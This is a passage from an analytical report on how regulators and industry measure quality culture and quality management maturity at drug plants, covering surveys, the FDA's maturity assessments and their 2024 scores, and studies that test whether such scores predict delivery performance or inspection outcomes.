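Other surveys have also found that views of quality culture vary with people's position in the company. Forbes Insights (2014), in a survey with the American Society for Quality, found that 59 percent of respondents believed their organisation had a comprehensive culture of quality. Among senior executives the figure was 75 percent, and among people with quality job titles it was less than half. *Creating an Assessment Indicator of Quality Culture Development* (Takahashi, Takarada and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of generic drug makers in Japan, carried out after several cases of illicit drug manufacturing there. Views of the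 culture again differed between top management, managers and other staff. Staff knew the corporate philosophy well, but the answers showed that companies were not giving people and facilities adequate resources.

A regulator who asks only executives will therefore probably get too favorable a picture. The gap between executives' and laboratory staff's views may also be worth measuring, because executives who think all is well when their laboratory staff disagree are presumably not hearing about problems.

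### How the method moves the score

Takahashi and colleagues received 294 replies from 37 licence holders and 61 manufacturing sites, or about three from each. With so few replies, a site's score could depend on whether one respondent was a manager or a machine operator.

The wording of survey items also affects the results. One attribute is whether quality topics come up in at least half of all-hands meetings. A plant that mentions quality at one of its two meetings a year earns a "yes", while a plant that discusses it at five of twelve gets a "no", although its staff hear about quality five times as often. "Leaders exemplify quality culture" doesn't specify which leaders, so a worker with an excellent supervisor and a reckless plant manager could honestly answer either way. A more specific question, such as "The last time someone here delayed a batch over a doubtful result, did their manager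 support them?", is harder to answer with a general impression.

Even with identical answers, the scoring method can reverse a ranking. McKinsey's survey, which nearly 40,000 people at about 110 sites had taken by 2017, uses top-box scoring, which normally counts only the most favourable answer. Suppose two plants each ask 100 workers whether they agree that they can report a mistake without getting into trouble:

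| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 50 | 20 |
| Agree | 10 | 75 |
| Neither | 0 | 5 |
| Disagree | 40 | 0 |
| Top-box score | 50% | 20% |
| All who agree | 60% | 95% |
| Average on a 1–5 scale | 3.70 | 4.15 |

Plant A does better on top-box scoring and worse on the other two measures. It also has 40 people who are afraid to report a mistake, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

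Anonymity matters more than it might seem, because workers who are afraid to report mistakes may also be afraid to admit it in a survey. Suppose 40 of 100 workers at the hurried plant are afraid, compared with 4 of 100 at the careful plant. If everyone answers honestly on an anonymous form, 60 percent at the hurried plant and 96 percent at the careful plant will say they are not afraid. If supervisors collect signed forms and half of the frightened workers hide their fear, those scores rise to 80 and 98 percent. The bias raises the worse plant's score more, and cuts the gap between the plants from 36 points to 18.

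Because replies to its 2014 survey were anonymous, PDA could not match them to particular plants' recalls or inspection results. Doing so would have been a far better test than comparing one set of answers with another. An outside body can avoid some of this problem by collecting the forms itself and reporting only the total for each plant.

A low response rate can distort the score in either direction. Suppose 120 of a plant's 200 staff think well of the culture and 80 do not, so the true score is 60 percent. If 72 of the satisfied staff reply but only 20 of the dissatisfied, the plant scores 78 percent (72 of 92). An outsider who sees only those replies can tell only that the true score is between 36 percent (72 of 200), if none of the other 108 staff think well of the culture, and 90 percent (180 of 200), if they all do. Dissatisfied staff may instead be more likely to reply, which would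 make the score too low.

McKinsey recommends surveying enough of the shop-floor workers who handle the product and checking that questions mean the same thing in every language. It reports that few companies regularly run a survey dedicated to quality culture. Most add a few questions on quality to a general staff survey, and these are usually not the best questions.

### PDA's assessment tool

PDA followed its own advice and developed an on-site assessment. Packaging World's *PDA Launches Quality Culture Assessment Tool Pilot* (2016) describes a call for 20 sites. Each site would need two or three auditors for a total of about 80 hours over six months, and every employee would take a survey of up to 30 minutes. In the end, 43 sites in the United States, Asia and Europe took part, according to Packaging World's *PDA Quality Culture Assessment*, and Schniepp reports more than 9,000 survey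 responses.

Trained assessors visit the site, interview people and rate it on a five-point scale. An early version of the assessment had 27 items, and PDA's *How to Measure Quality Management Maturity* describes a later one with 21. On manufacturing technology, a site is at level 2 if it tries to keep equipment running past its normal life and breakdowns disrupt production. At the higher end, the site routinely plans for and invests in new equipment. On metrics, level 4 includes discussing the figures throughout operations, down to the shop floor. These practices are harder to fake than a line in a newsletter, because an assessor can ask an operator which figures the team discussed last week.

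American Pharmaceutical Review's *PDA Trains Six Auditors from Two Companies in Quality Culture Assessment Tool Pilot* describes the pilot's most valuable feature, a planned test of whether assessors' ratings of a site's attributes correlated with what its staff said about behaviour. Because the two scores would come from different people, one person's tendency to tick "yes" could not produce a correlation. But when PDA later made its case for the tool, it relied on the 2014 survey and the St. Gallen research and gave no result for this test.

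PDA also wanted to know whether the tool was reproducible and could distinguish between sites. It has since said that the tool can distinguish between them, but that is a weak test on its own, because random scores would also differ from site to site. A more important test is whether two assessors who visit a site separately give it the same level.

Participants told PDA that talking to people in person revealed more about the culture than a survey alone, though assessors had to prepare well and approach the visit differently from an ordinary audit. PDA had trained more than 100 regulators from the United States and Britain by 2020. One regulator said the training could help identify culture problems in a company, and another planned to consider quality culture when reviewing data from industry.

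When PDA compared the tool's 21 items with ten attributes that St. Gallen had found best at distinguishing mature plants, only five clearly matched, and the tool did not cover relations with suppliers. Companies also use the tool to choose contract manufacturers, and some contract manufacturers have assessed themselves to impress potential clients. These manufacturers have a reason to rate themselves generously, because a high rating is more likely to win a contract, even though an honest one might help them improve.

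### The 2025 standard

In 2019 PDA proposed turning the tool into an American National Standard. Foster announced the working group in *Task Group Formed to Craft PDA Quality Culture Standard* and wrote that the standard would be a comprehensive assessment tool with training. By the time PDA (2024) invited public comments on a draft, the title had changed from "Quality Culture Assessment Tool" to "Assessment of Quality Culture Guidance Documents, Models, and Tools". PDA published the standard, PDA/ANSI 06-2025, in February 2025 as a guide to other people's methods of assessing plants rather than an assessment tool of its own.

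The standard names five focus topics: leadership commitment, communication and collaboration, employee ownership and engagement, continuous improvement, and technical excellence. PDA's own tool has the same five headings. The standard defines quality culture as "the overriding attitude, both expressed and implied, of an organization towards quality" (quoted in BioPharm International's *Guidance on Quality Culture Standards*, 2025). Companies and regulators therefore have agreed terms and a list of subjects an assessment should cover.

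They have no agreed measurement. The standard compares how existing models handle the five topics, but PDA (2025) says it "does not provide pro and con opinions" and leaves each organisation to choose what suits it. That is reasonable for a company that wants to improve, since a testing laboratory depends more on its people and a factory more on its machines. But it leaves open which questions to ask, who should answer them and what counts as a good score. Two plants could both follow the standard, choose different models and get scores that a regulator cannot compare.

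## Ratings by assessors: the FDA's quality management maturity programme

PDA's standard didn't give drug makers a common measurement, and the FDA has been trying to build one since 2020. In its quality management maturity programme, a team of assessors visits a drug plant, questions its staff and scores its practices from 1 to 5. Unlike a survey, an assessor can ask follow-up questions or ask to see the file, so this method is more likely to distinguish careful plants from hurried ones. But the scores also depend on who the assessors are, whom they meet and which plants let them in.

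### An assessment from start to finish

Participation is voluntary. In its February 2026 call for a third round of participants, the FDA asks for plants that make at least one drug sold in the United States, have had at least one routine inspection, and are currently classified as either "no action indicated" or "voluntary action indicated", the two acceptable classifications. The agency chooses up to nine plants and tries to reflect the variety of the industry.

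Each plant then receives an orientation and a questionnaire that lists the assessment topics. In 2024 the questionnaire included sample questions, and the orientation took place at least six weeks before the assessments began, according to the FDA's *Additional Information Regarding the January 25, 2024 Federal Register Notice* (2024). This advance information helps a plant find the right documents and experts, but it would also give the hurried plant six weeks to find the one batch it held back last year. Plants receive an agenda and choose which employees attend, so the hurried plant's supervisor could leave out any analyst who might complain.

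Three assessors then spend up to five days on interviews in five areas, which the FDA describes in its 2023 white paper:

- Management commitment to quality: managers set clear quality goals, pay for them and make sure staff know them.
- Business continuity: the plant has backup suppliers, sensible stocks and a plan for disruptions.
- Advanced pharmaceutical quality system: the plant looks for risks and acts before something fails.
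- Technical excellence: the plant keeps reliable data, combines it from different sources and adopts new technology where it helps.
- Employee engagement and empowerment: staff suggest changes and take part without fear of reprisal.

Management commitment and employee engagement are largely about culture, but business continuity is more about planning. A plant can have a second supplier for every ingredient even if its analysts are afraid to report a failing test.

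*QMM as a Framework for Driving Operational Performance and Business Excellence* (Twum, 2026) gives examples of what assessors look for. A less mature plant services its machines when the vendor recommends it, while a more mature one also uses its own breakdown records to decide when. A less mature plant makes improvements because an inspection is coming or an audit went badly, whereas a more mature one puts someone in charge of improvement and sets measurable goals.

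Assessors turn the answers into scores with a rubric, which describes what each level means for each question. Twum showed the rubric for how a plant uses risk management in its decisions. At level 1, the plant doesn't consider risk. At level 2 it considers risk inconsistently, at level 3 systematically in commercial manufacturing, and at level 4 systematically at every stage of a product's life. At level 5 the plant has "optimized" the practice. The first four levels are fairly concrete, but two sensible assessors could easily disagree about whether a plant has optimised its risk management or merely uses it at every stage.

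Plants have to back up their answers to get full credit, so the rating depends heavily on which records the assessors read. The hurried plant might have a risk form for every batch, all marked "low risk". An assessor who sees only the procedure and a few completed forms could reasonably choose level 3, but one who reads the ten investigations that blame "probable analyst error" would want to know why the same explanation recurs.

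Afterwards, the plant receives a report that gives and explains its score for each area and each topic within it. For each area, the report also lists two or three strengths and two or three possible improvements, which makes 10 to 15 suggested improvements in all. The FDA encourages the plant to pick at least one and write a plan. The agency meets with the plant after about three months to discuss the plan and after about six to discuss progress. It does not score the plant again at either meeting, so it hears about improvement from the plant rather than measuring it.

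### The pilots

The assessment grew out of two pilots that contractors ran for the FDA between October 2020 and March 2022. *CDER's Quality Management Maturity Pilots* (Maguire, 2022) describes both. Pacific Force Consulting Group assessed seven American plants that make finished drugs. Each plant first rated itself on 24 questions, and the assessors followed up on unclear answers. Shabas Solutions assessed eight foreign plants that make active ingredients, using 66 questions and no self-rating. Both contractors worked entirely online because of the pandemic.

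Participants estimated that the process took each plant about 100 hours, though this varied a lot with how many people joined the meetings. That is less than the 144 hours a year per establishment that ISPE's estimate implied for quality metrics.

Maguire showed part of one American plant's results, in which the assessors gave the same level as the plant on six of nine items and one level higher on the other three. This could mean that plants judge themselves honestly, or even harshly. But the assessors considered the plant's own ratings before settling on theirs, so the agreement partly results from the method, and one plant's results may not be typical. FDA Law Blog's *News on FDA’s Quality Management Maturity Program* criticises the agency's 2023 paper on the pilots for including little about how often the two sets of scores agreed.

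The FDA reported several problems with the assessments. Some questions were long, full of jargon or several questions in one. Others overlapped, so plants kept answering "As we explained earlier". A strict time limit per question cut some discussions short and left time over in others. Assessors sometimes lectured the plant or strayed off topic out of curiosity. The rubrics were so complicated that scoring became subjective.

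Assessors also asked leading or yes-or-no questions, which is a serious problem when assessing culture. Managers at a careful plant and a hurried one will both say yes to "Do you encourage staff to report problems?" "Tell me about the last time an analyst's result held up a shipment" is more revealing, because managers at the careful plant will have an example and those at the hurried plant may struggle to give one.

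The most serious gap was that assessors could not talk to staff on site without their managers present. Both contractors told the FDA that assessors would need to speak separately with people at different levels to judge the culture properly. Most of the 2024 assessments did include a site visit, but the FDA's three annual calls for volunteers mention no private interviews with shop-floor staff, and the plant still decides who attends.

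### A unanimous vote for an unfinished tool

In November 2022 the FDA asked an advisory committee of outside experts whether it should establish a maturity programme to encourage investment in mature quality practices. All nine voting members said yes, but several expected the programme to be hard to implement, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of Pharmaceutical Science and Clinical Pharmacology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022).

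The vote endorsed the programme's aim, since there was no finished protocol or rubric to endorse. Officials had told members at the start that they would not hear specific details of the ratings. In the transcript (FDA, 2022), a representative of generic drug makers argued that culture and workforce management would be harder to standardise and validate than quality metrics. PDA's representative supported the programme but urged the agency to include feedback from the shop floor as well as from site leaders.

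Generic manufacturers had reason to dislike a rating that might cost them money, but their point about standardisation was good, since the FDA had already struggled to define what counted as a rejected batch. A year later, *Industry groups express misgivings on FDA’s QMM program* (Eglovitch, 2023) reported that trade groups still objected to the scoring and saw no clear regulatory incentive to take part.

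### When assessors disagree

In the pilot with finished-drug plants, assessors scored each answer as a percentage within the range for its level. If their scores differed by more than 15 percent, any assessor whose score stood apart from the rest had to defend it to the team, and the discussion continued until everyone agreed on a score.

Discussing scores before agreeing on one can help assessors correct mistakes. One assessor may have noticed a document that the others missed, and explaining a score is a good way to find out that it rests on a misunderstanding. But a confident or senior colleague can also talk the others out of a correct judgement. The final score doesn't show how much the assessors disagreed at first. A plant whose assessors began at levels 2, 3 and 4 and settled on 3 gets the same score as one where all three chose 3 from the start.

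The FDA still uses teams of three to reduce bias, and it monitors and resolves differences between assessors. How much this helps depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each assessor's score typically misses the true one by 0.6 of a level. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the three will typically miss by about 0.35 (0.6 ÷ √3). But all three hear the same presentation from the same hand-picked staff, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.7, the average will typically miss by about 0.54 (0.6 × √((1 + 2 × 0.7) ÷ 3)), hardly better than one assessor alone.

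The inconsistent scoring that Twum reported after the 2024 round is therefore a concern, and he gave no figures for the size of the differences. In its accounts of that round, the FDA does not mention sending two teams separately to the same plant to compare their scores.

### The 2024 scores

The FDA assessed nine plants between June and December 2024, four of them on site, four partly on site and one remotely. They included makers of generic and brand-name drugs and a contract testing laboratory. The agency published the scores without naming the plants. The averages below are calculated from the agency's figures.

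| Plant | Management commitment | Business continuity | Advanced quality system | Technical excellence | Employee engagement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| B | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| C | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| D | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| E | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| F | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
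| G | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| H | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| I | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Eglovitch (2026), in *QMM*, reported that many plants scored 4 out of 5 on management commitment and employee engagement, while many averaged 3 on advanced quality systems and technical excellence. The table shows the same pattern but a smaller gap. Five plants scored at least 4.0 on management commitment and six on employee engagement, compared with three in each of the other two areas. Those two areas each averaged 3.6, closer to 4 than to 3.

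The scores for individual topics complicate the contrast further. Within advanced quality systems, plants averaged 3.3 on risk management but 4.0 on continual improvement. Within technical excellence, they averaged 3.4 on data but 3.9 on adopting new technology. So plants did about as well on continual improvement and new technology as on management commitment, and their weak spots were risk management and data.

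Differences between plants account for about 87 percent of the variation among the 45 scores in the table, and differences between areas for about 5 percent. Random scoring would almost never produce this pattern, because a plant's five scores would be unrelated. This is some evidence that the FDA's tool measures a real characteristic of the plants.

The consistency between scores may partly reflect a first impression. The same team scored all five areas, and assessors who were impressed early in the visit may have scored later areas more generously, which psychologists call the halo effect. Having different assessors score different areas would show how much of the consistency remains.

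### Easy marks or strong volunteers?

Eight of the nine plants scored higher on average in the two cultural areas than in technical excellence and advanced quality systems. The average gap was about a third of a level, and plants B and C accounted for more than half of it. Some gap was inevitable because the FDA chose the highest and lowest areas after seeing the scores. But chance alone probably doesn't explain why eight of nine plants differed in the same direction.

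Cultural questions may be easier to do well on. A plant needs a system that works when an assessor asks to see it to score well on data, but for engagement it needs employees who talk convincingly about their work, and the plant chooses the employees. The levels may also not be equally hard to reach. A 4 for engagement and a 4 for data come from different descriptions, so the two scores are hard to compare.

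On the other hand, these plants may really have been better at managing people than data. Managers who volunteer for a five-day outside assessment probably care more about quality than most. A plant can also have good staff and poor computer systems, especially if its owners won't pay for new ones. And the assessors did give some low marks for culture. Plant G received 1.8 for rewards and recognition and 2.0 for personnel management, and it was the only plant to do worse on the cultural areas than on the other two.

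But management commitment averaged only 0.04 of a level more than business continuity, and it should have stood out if committed managers were the main reason. Employee engagement stood out instead, and that is the score a plant can raise most by choosing who attends. This slightly favours the easy-marks explanation, though nine plants are too few to settle it. It would help to compare the scores with an anonymous survey of all staff, much as PDA planned to do in its own pilot.

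### The wall between assessors and inspectors

The FDA keeps its assessors separate from the people who enforce the rules. In 2024, each team had one contractor and two members of the agency's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality, neither of whom could be working in inspections or compliance. Eglovitch's report calls the teams independent third-party assessors, which is only partly right. Since 2025, the agency has called for teams of its own drug-centre staff, excluding the office that inspects plants.

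A plant can also decline a maturity assessment without penalty, whereas refusing an inspection breaks the law. In the white paper, the FDA states that it does not intend to use the information it gathers to evaluate compliance or support regulatory action, so that both sides can speak openly. This makes sense, because a manager who thinks that admitting a weakness will lead to a warning letter won't admit one, and the assessment will be less accurate as a result.

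However, the separation may not extend to the scores. In a briefing document for the 2022 meeting, the FDA (2022) listed better decisions about when and how often to inspect among the benefits of maturity ratings. It also named separating the ratings clearly from compliance as a challenge. At the meeting, one official called it "imperative" to use the scores to improve how the agency chooses which plants to inspect. Scheduling an inspection arguably isn't a regulatory action, so the white paper's promise may not rule out using the scores for it.

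An agency could withhold interview notes from inspectors and still give them the scores. But if inspectors visit a plant that scores 2 sooner than one that scores 4, plants have nearly as much reason to hide problems from assessors as from inspectors. Although the FDA wants to use the scores, doing so discourages the openness it needs to make them accurate.

Separating assessors from inspectors also creates a dilemma when an assessor finds something dangerous. Suppose an analyst at the hurried plant mentions that it shipped ten weak batches last year. If the assessors tell the inspectors, other plants will learn to be more guarded. If they don't, the FDA will have known that patients were taking bad tablets and done nothing. The phrase "not intended" to support regulatory action leaves room for an exception, but the FDA doesn't explain in its annual calls for volunteers what would happen.

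### Who never gets a score

At the 2022 meeting, committee member Frances Richmond asked what would happen if the plants most likely to fail an inspection never applied, and what the FDA would do if a top-rated plant failed one. Officials replied that a top-rated plant would very rarely fail, and that they would re-examine the tool if one did. They agreed that weaker plants had the most to gain, and said they would try not to publish information or offer rewards in a way that discouraged those plants from applying.

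The eligibility rule makes it hard to find out whether the officials are right, because the FDA has tried its ratings only on plants with acceptable inspection verdicts. More than 90 percent of inspections end in such a verdict, so the rule probably excludes only a small share of plants, but these have the most serious known problems, and nobody knows whether they would score 2 or 4.

Plants volunteer for the programme, so those that apply may not represent the industry. Suppose half of 7,000 plants are strong and half are weak, and that 1 percent of the strong plants volunteer but only 0.2 percent of the weak ones do. The FDA will then have 35 strong applicants and 7 weak ones, so 83 percent of applicants will be strong, compared with 50 percent of the industry. Choosing a good mix of generic makers, brand-name makers and laboratories from these applicants does not correct this bias.

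Weak plants sometimes volunteer, as plants A and G show. One official suggested at the meeting that managers at an older plant might volunteer because a poor assessment could help them persuade the owners to invest. Plants A and G both had acceptable inspection classifications, but A scored below 3 in four areas and G in all five. If those scores are roughly right, they support the FDA's original argument that a plant can satisfy inspectors and still be far behind its peers.

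### The later rounds

Participants in 2024 liked the reports and the open discussions but found parts of the assessment repetitive. In its 2025 call for volunteers, the FDA said it had shortened the protocol, reworded questions and updated the rubric. It also widened eligibility by accepting an inspection at any time in the past. The original call, *Voluntary Quality Management Maturity Prototype Assessment Protocol Evaluation Program* (2024), had required one within the previous five years.

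The second round ran from September 2025 to April 2026. The FDA accepted applications for the third from February to April 2026. Improving the tool between rounds was sensible, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. If a plant scored 3.6 in 2024 and 3.9 in a later round, either the plant or the rubric might have changed.

After applications for the third round had closed, the FDA's *CDER Quality Management Maturity* page still described the programme as one the agency "is establishing" and gave no scores from the second or third round. The three rounds cover at most 27 plants, up to nine in each, while the FDA oversees about 7,000 human drug manufacturing sites, not counting makers of medical gases and the hand sanitiser producers it added during the pandemic.

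Richmond estimated that a compulsory programme would need more than a thousand assessors, and she doubted that the FDA or its contractors could find enough people with the skill to avoid constant disputes over ratings. Her number is plausible for annual visits. If three people spent five days at each plant, visiting all 7,000 plants would take 105,000 working days. That would require about 480 people working 220 days a year, not counting preparation, travel and report writing. Visiting each plant every five years would cut that to about 95 people, but by the end of the cycle a score might describe managers who had left years earlier.

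## Do the drug industry's scores predict failures?

A culture or maturity score helps a regulator only if plants with low scores go on to fail more often than plants with high ones. Researchers have compared these scores with plants' delivery records and inspection results and found mostly weak relationships. They have barely begun to compare the scores with recalls, shortages or harm to patients.

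Much of this work comes from the University of St. Gallen, whose research on quality metrics the FDA funded from July 2016 to June 2019. According to *St.Gallen FDA Quality Metrics Research*, the main aim was to find measures that could show a plant's current quality and predict quality failures and drug shortages.

### On-time delivery

Friedli and colleagues used the university's existing benchmarking database, which then covered 339 plants. They judged how well each plant's quality system worked by the share of orders it delivered on time and in full. An order counts if it ships within a day of the agreed date, is within 3 percent of the quantity ordered, and is of the right quality. They compared the culture scores of the best tenth of plants on this measure with those of the worst tenth, about 34 plants in each group.

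The culture score had three parts. Two were the self-ratings of behaviour and maturity from the St. Gallen replication of PDA's survey. The third, "engagement", was based mostly on figures from plant records, such as suggestions per employee, sick leave, accidents and staff turnover. The best deliverers scored higher than the worst on all three parts (p = 0.007 for engagement, 0.036 for behaviour and 0.039 for maturity). On engagement, the best deliverers averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the worst.

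With 34 plants in each group, those p-values correspond to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations for engagement and about 0.5 for each of the self-ratings. In a random pair with one plant from each group, the better deliverer would have the higher behaviour score about 64 percent of the time. Leaving out the middle 80 percent of plants makes the relationship look stronger than it is. A correlation of only 0.15 to 0.20 across all plants could produce gaps of this size.

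The engagement figures separated the two groups better than the self-ratings did, perhaps because it is easier to inflate a rating of managers' commitment than a sick leave figure. But the obvious figures can mislead too. Bernasconi and colleagues report that plants with weaker quality systems have a larger share of their staff in quality roles, because their unstable processes need more checking. A regulator who took a big quality department as a sign of a good culture would wrongly rank these plants above those with stronger systems.

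The researchers compared culture and delivery over the same period, so none of this is strictly prediction. Good habits may make deliveries punctual, but always being late may also make a plant a miserable place to work, so people leave or stop making suggestions. MQ's *Increasing the effectiveness of the quality system by promoting the quality culture* suggests that the link between culture and delivery holds even after allowing for stable processes and reliable suppliers, but the test compared two averages and adjusted for no other factors.

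On-time delivery is also an odd test of quality culture, because a plant that holds a doubtful batch to check it will deliver late. If the plant ships the batch unchecked, the order counts as a success even if the tablets are weak, because nobody has found out. The measure therefore can't show whether staff are willing to stop and check. Careful plants may still deliver more reliably over several years, since they fix the causes of their problems.

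### The Quality Benchmarking Study

Fellows and colleagues tested individual practices on a larger scale. Under an FDA contract, the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet worked with St. Gallen to recruit 208 plants that make drugs for the American market. Of these, 84 were in Asia, 57 in Europe, 54 in the Americas and 13 elsewhere. All volunteered, so the sample probably leans towards better plants, as the FDA's own assessments do.

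Each plant rated itself from 1 to 5 on 18 practices. Five concerned organisation, such as whether customers often give feedback. Another five concerned staff, such as whether employees know how the product affects patients and whether senior managers take part in quality reviews. The other eight were technical. The plants also supplied 13 performance indicators, which the researchers sorted into four groups:

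- Delivery: orders delivered on time and in full, supplies received on time and in full, customer complaints, and whether the laboratory keeps to its standard lead time.
- Quality: rejected batches, recurring deviations, invalidated failing results, the time taken to close a deviation, and quality staff as a share of all staff.
- Maintenance: unplanned maintenance, and maintenance staff as a share of all staff.
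- People: accidents and sick leave.

The researchers converted each indicator to a percentile among plants that make the same type of product, then averaged the percentiles within each group. Only five practices had a significant positive correlation with any of the four scores. All five were technical and correlated significantly only with the delivery score. The table gives their Spearman correlations, which compare how plants rank on two measures.

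| Practice | Delivery | Quality | Maintenance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes statistically | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Formal risk management, with trained staff | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Spare parts for bottleneck machines | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Orderly workplaces (the "5S" method) | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Checking whether corrective actions worked | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

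Squaring the delivery correlations shows that each practice accounts for only 3 to 5 percent of the variation in plants' delivery ranks. Guldenmund found about the same percentage for safety climate and safety performance.

Some of the five correlations may be flukes. Eighteen practices and four scores make 72 correlations, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance would produce about two significant positive ones. A common strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 208 plants and a two-sided test, even the correlation of 0.22 would narrowly fail it. But flukes would probably not all involve the delivery score. There may be one real but small relationship that appears five times because plants that are good at one technical practice tend to be good at the others.

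Fellows and colleagues then looked for the level of each practice that best separated plants with good delivery from those with poor delivery. For spare parts it was level 5, where a plant keeps extra parts for all its bottleneck machines. Plants at that level averaged 50 on the delivery score, and the rest averaged 41. For statistical monitoring it was level 3. Plants at or above that level averaged 51, and the rest averaged 41. Plants that reached the chosen level on at least four of the five practices averaged 55, compared with 42 for the others. Because the researchers chose these levels after seeing the data, the gaps look larger and more certain than they would in a new sample.

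The organisational and staff items, which are the closest to culture, did worse. None had a significant positive correlation with anything, including rejected batches and the other quality indicators. They may still be useful, because a study of 208 plants would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 30 percent of the time. They are also harder to answer accurately. A manager can look up how many processes the plant monitors statistically, but has to guess how well employees understand their effect on patients, and most managers will probably guess high. The earlier St. Gallen comparison did find better behaviour scores at the plants with the best delivery performance, but it averaged 26 items, which removes much of the noise in any single answer.

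Fellows and colleagues warn that correlation doesn't imply causation, and that a practice may be important even if it showed no correlation in their study. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that certain practices "enable" better performance. The warning is fair, but the study gives no support for scoring plants on practices that showed no correlation. Management commitment and employee engagement are two of the five areas in the FDA's maturity rating.

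### Inspection results

Inspection results are a more independent test because the inspector, rather than the plant, decides the outcome. *Predicting Quality Risks in Pharmaceutical Production*, by Bernasconi, Grothkopp and colleagues, describes an analysis from the last year of the St. Gallen project that split plants at the median on four measures of good practice, including quality maturity. On all four, the lower half had more inspections that called for action. In *Analysis of the Effects of Operational Excellence Implementation on Inspection Outcomes*, Eich and Friedli (2021) matched the University of St. Gallen's data with published FDA results and found that plants with more advanced practices were more likely to get good inspection results. The relationship was stronger for practices about managing quality. They caution that their dataset was limited and had too many European plants.

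The median-split analysis counted both "voluntary action indicated" and "official action indicated" as bad outcomes. But the FDA considers a plant with a voluntary-action verdict acceptable, so much of the result may reflect the difference between a clean pass and a pass with voluntary action indicated.

The pattern is also uneven. *From Quality Maturity to Quality Performance* (Friedli, 2021) grouped plants in the United States, Europe and India by maturity and performance, and gave the share of each group's inspections that ended in "no action indicated". This allows six comparisons between more and less mature plants in the same region with similar performance. The more mature plants had a higher share of these clean inspections in three comparisons and a lower share in the other three. The gaps in their favour were much larger. The largest was 41 percent against zero, though a share of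 exactly zero usually means that the group was tiny. The largest gap against them was 40 percent against 50.

### RiskSurve

The most ambitious attempt at prediction is RiskSurve, a machine-learning model that St. Gallen developed for the FDA between 2021 and 2023. *Building Quality Management Science to Improve Drug Manufacturing* (Friedli and Bernasconi, 2024) describes four types of input: plant data such as rejected batches, maturity ratings, compliance history, and "external signals", meaning public web information, including proxies for employee culture. The model combines many decision trees to predict first whether a plant's inspection will be clean and then, if not, whether the action will be voluntary or official.

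| Step | Accuracy | F1 score for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or not | 57% | Clean 27%, not clean 69% |
| Voluntary or official action | 88% | Voluntary 92%, official 67% |

An F1 score combines how often the model is right when it predicts a class, and what share of that class's members it finds. A perfect score is 100 percent.

The accuracy figures mean little without base rates, which are how often each result occurs. Qualifyze's *Inspection Readiness* cites an FDA report in which 18 percent of 1,309 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year ended in official action. (An older figure was below 10 percent, but the 2025 count includes inspections by partner regulators.) Someone who always predicted "no official action" would have been right 82 percent of the time without identifying any bad plants.

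Friedli and Bernasconi's slides give no base rates for their sample, but the scores allow a rough reconstruction of the results. In the first step, out of every 100 inspections, the model correctly identified about 8 clean ones and 49 that were not clean, and got the other 43 wrong. Predicting "not clean" every time would lose the 8 correct clean predictions but gain every case the model wrongly called clean. The model therefore beats this rule only if fewer than 8 of its 43 mistakes were of that kind.

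The second step looks better. Out of every eight plants, the model correctly put about six in the voluntary class and one in the official class, and got one wrong. Always answering "voluntary" would be right for six or seven of the eight, depending on whether the misclassified plant belonged in the official or the voluntary class, so the model is at most about 13 percentage points more accurate. Unlike that rule, the model did find some of the plants in serious trouble. However, the researchers tried three versions of the inspection result to be predicted, and the F1 score for official action was 40 percent on one, zero on another and 67 percent on the one they kept. Such large swings suggest that the model had very few official-action cases to learn from.

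Only 7 of the model's 37 variables came from maturity, compared with 16 from compliance history, 9 from external signals and 5 from plant data. Compliance history also had more candidate variables than maturity (28 compared with 16), so these counts slightly exaggerate the difference. Friedli and Bernasconi write that the best accuracy requires a balanced mix of all four types. However, they report no comparison of the model's accuracy with and without the maturity variables, which would be needed to show how much maturity adds.

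It is also unsurprising that past inspections help predict future ones. A plant with old equipment will probably still have it at the next inspection, and inspectors who have read a bad report may look harder.

The team then designed an "excellence score" for ranking plants, which combines maturity and performance but gives maturity more weight. A plant that scores 80 on maturity and 60 on performance therefore ranks above one that scores 60 on maturity and 80 on performance. The researchers justify this by arguing that maturity is the basis for lasting performance. That may be true, but the ranking can't be evidence for it because they built that assumption into the score.

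The FDA wanted a maturity score because inspections did not give it or hospital buyers enough information about which plants were reliable. Twum stresses that the maturity assessment does not evaluate compliance and cannot replace an inspection. If the score always matched the inspector's verdict, it would help the FDA decide which plants to inspect first but give buyers no new information. If it matched only loosely, it might be measuring something that inspectors miss or might just be inaccurate, and inspection results can't show which.

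### What happens after an inspection

Inspections may also change the culture that researchers are trying to measure. Friedli and Bernasconi report that inspections strengthened the effect of good quality practices on a plant's "continuous improvement mindset", though the inspections' influence faded over time. The result is surprising because the St. Gallen team identified eight obstacles to continuous improvement in drug plants, and several were regulatory. For example, a plant that changes a process may have to validate it again, which makes people reluctant to change anything.

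The FDA doesn't inspect plants at random, so recently inspected plants may differ from the others in other ways. But if the effect is real, two identical plants could get different culture scores because inspectors visited one in the spring and the other four years ago. This could affect the FDA's own maturity scores, since the agency now accepts plants regardless of when they were last inspected. Friedli and Bernasconi suggest that a maturity programme might help sustain good practices between inspections, though nobody has tested whether its effect would fade too.

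### The FDA's economic case

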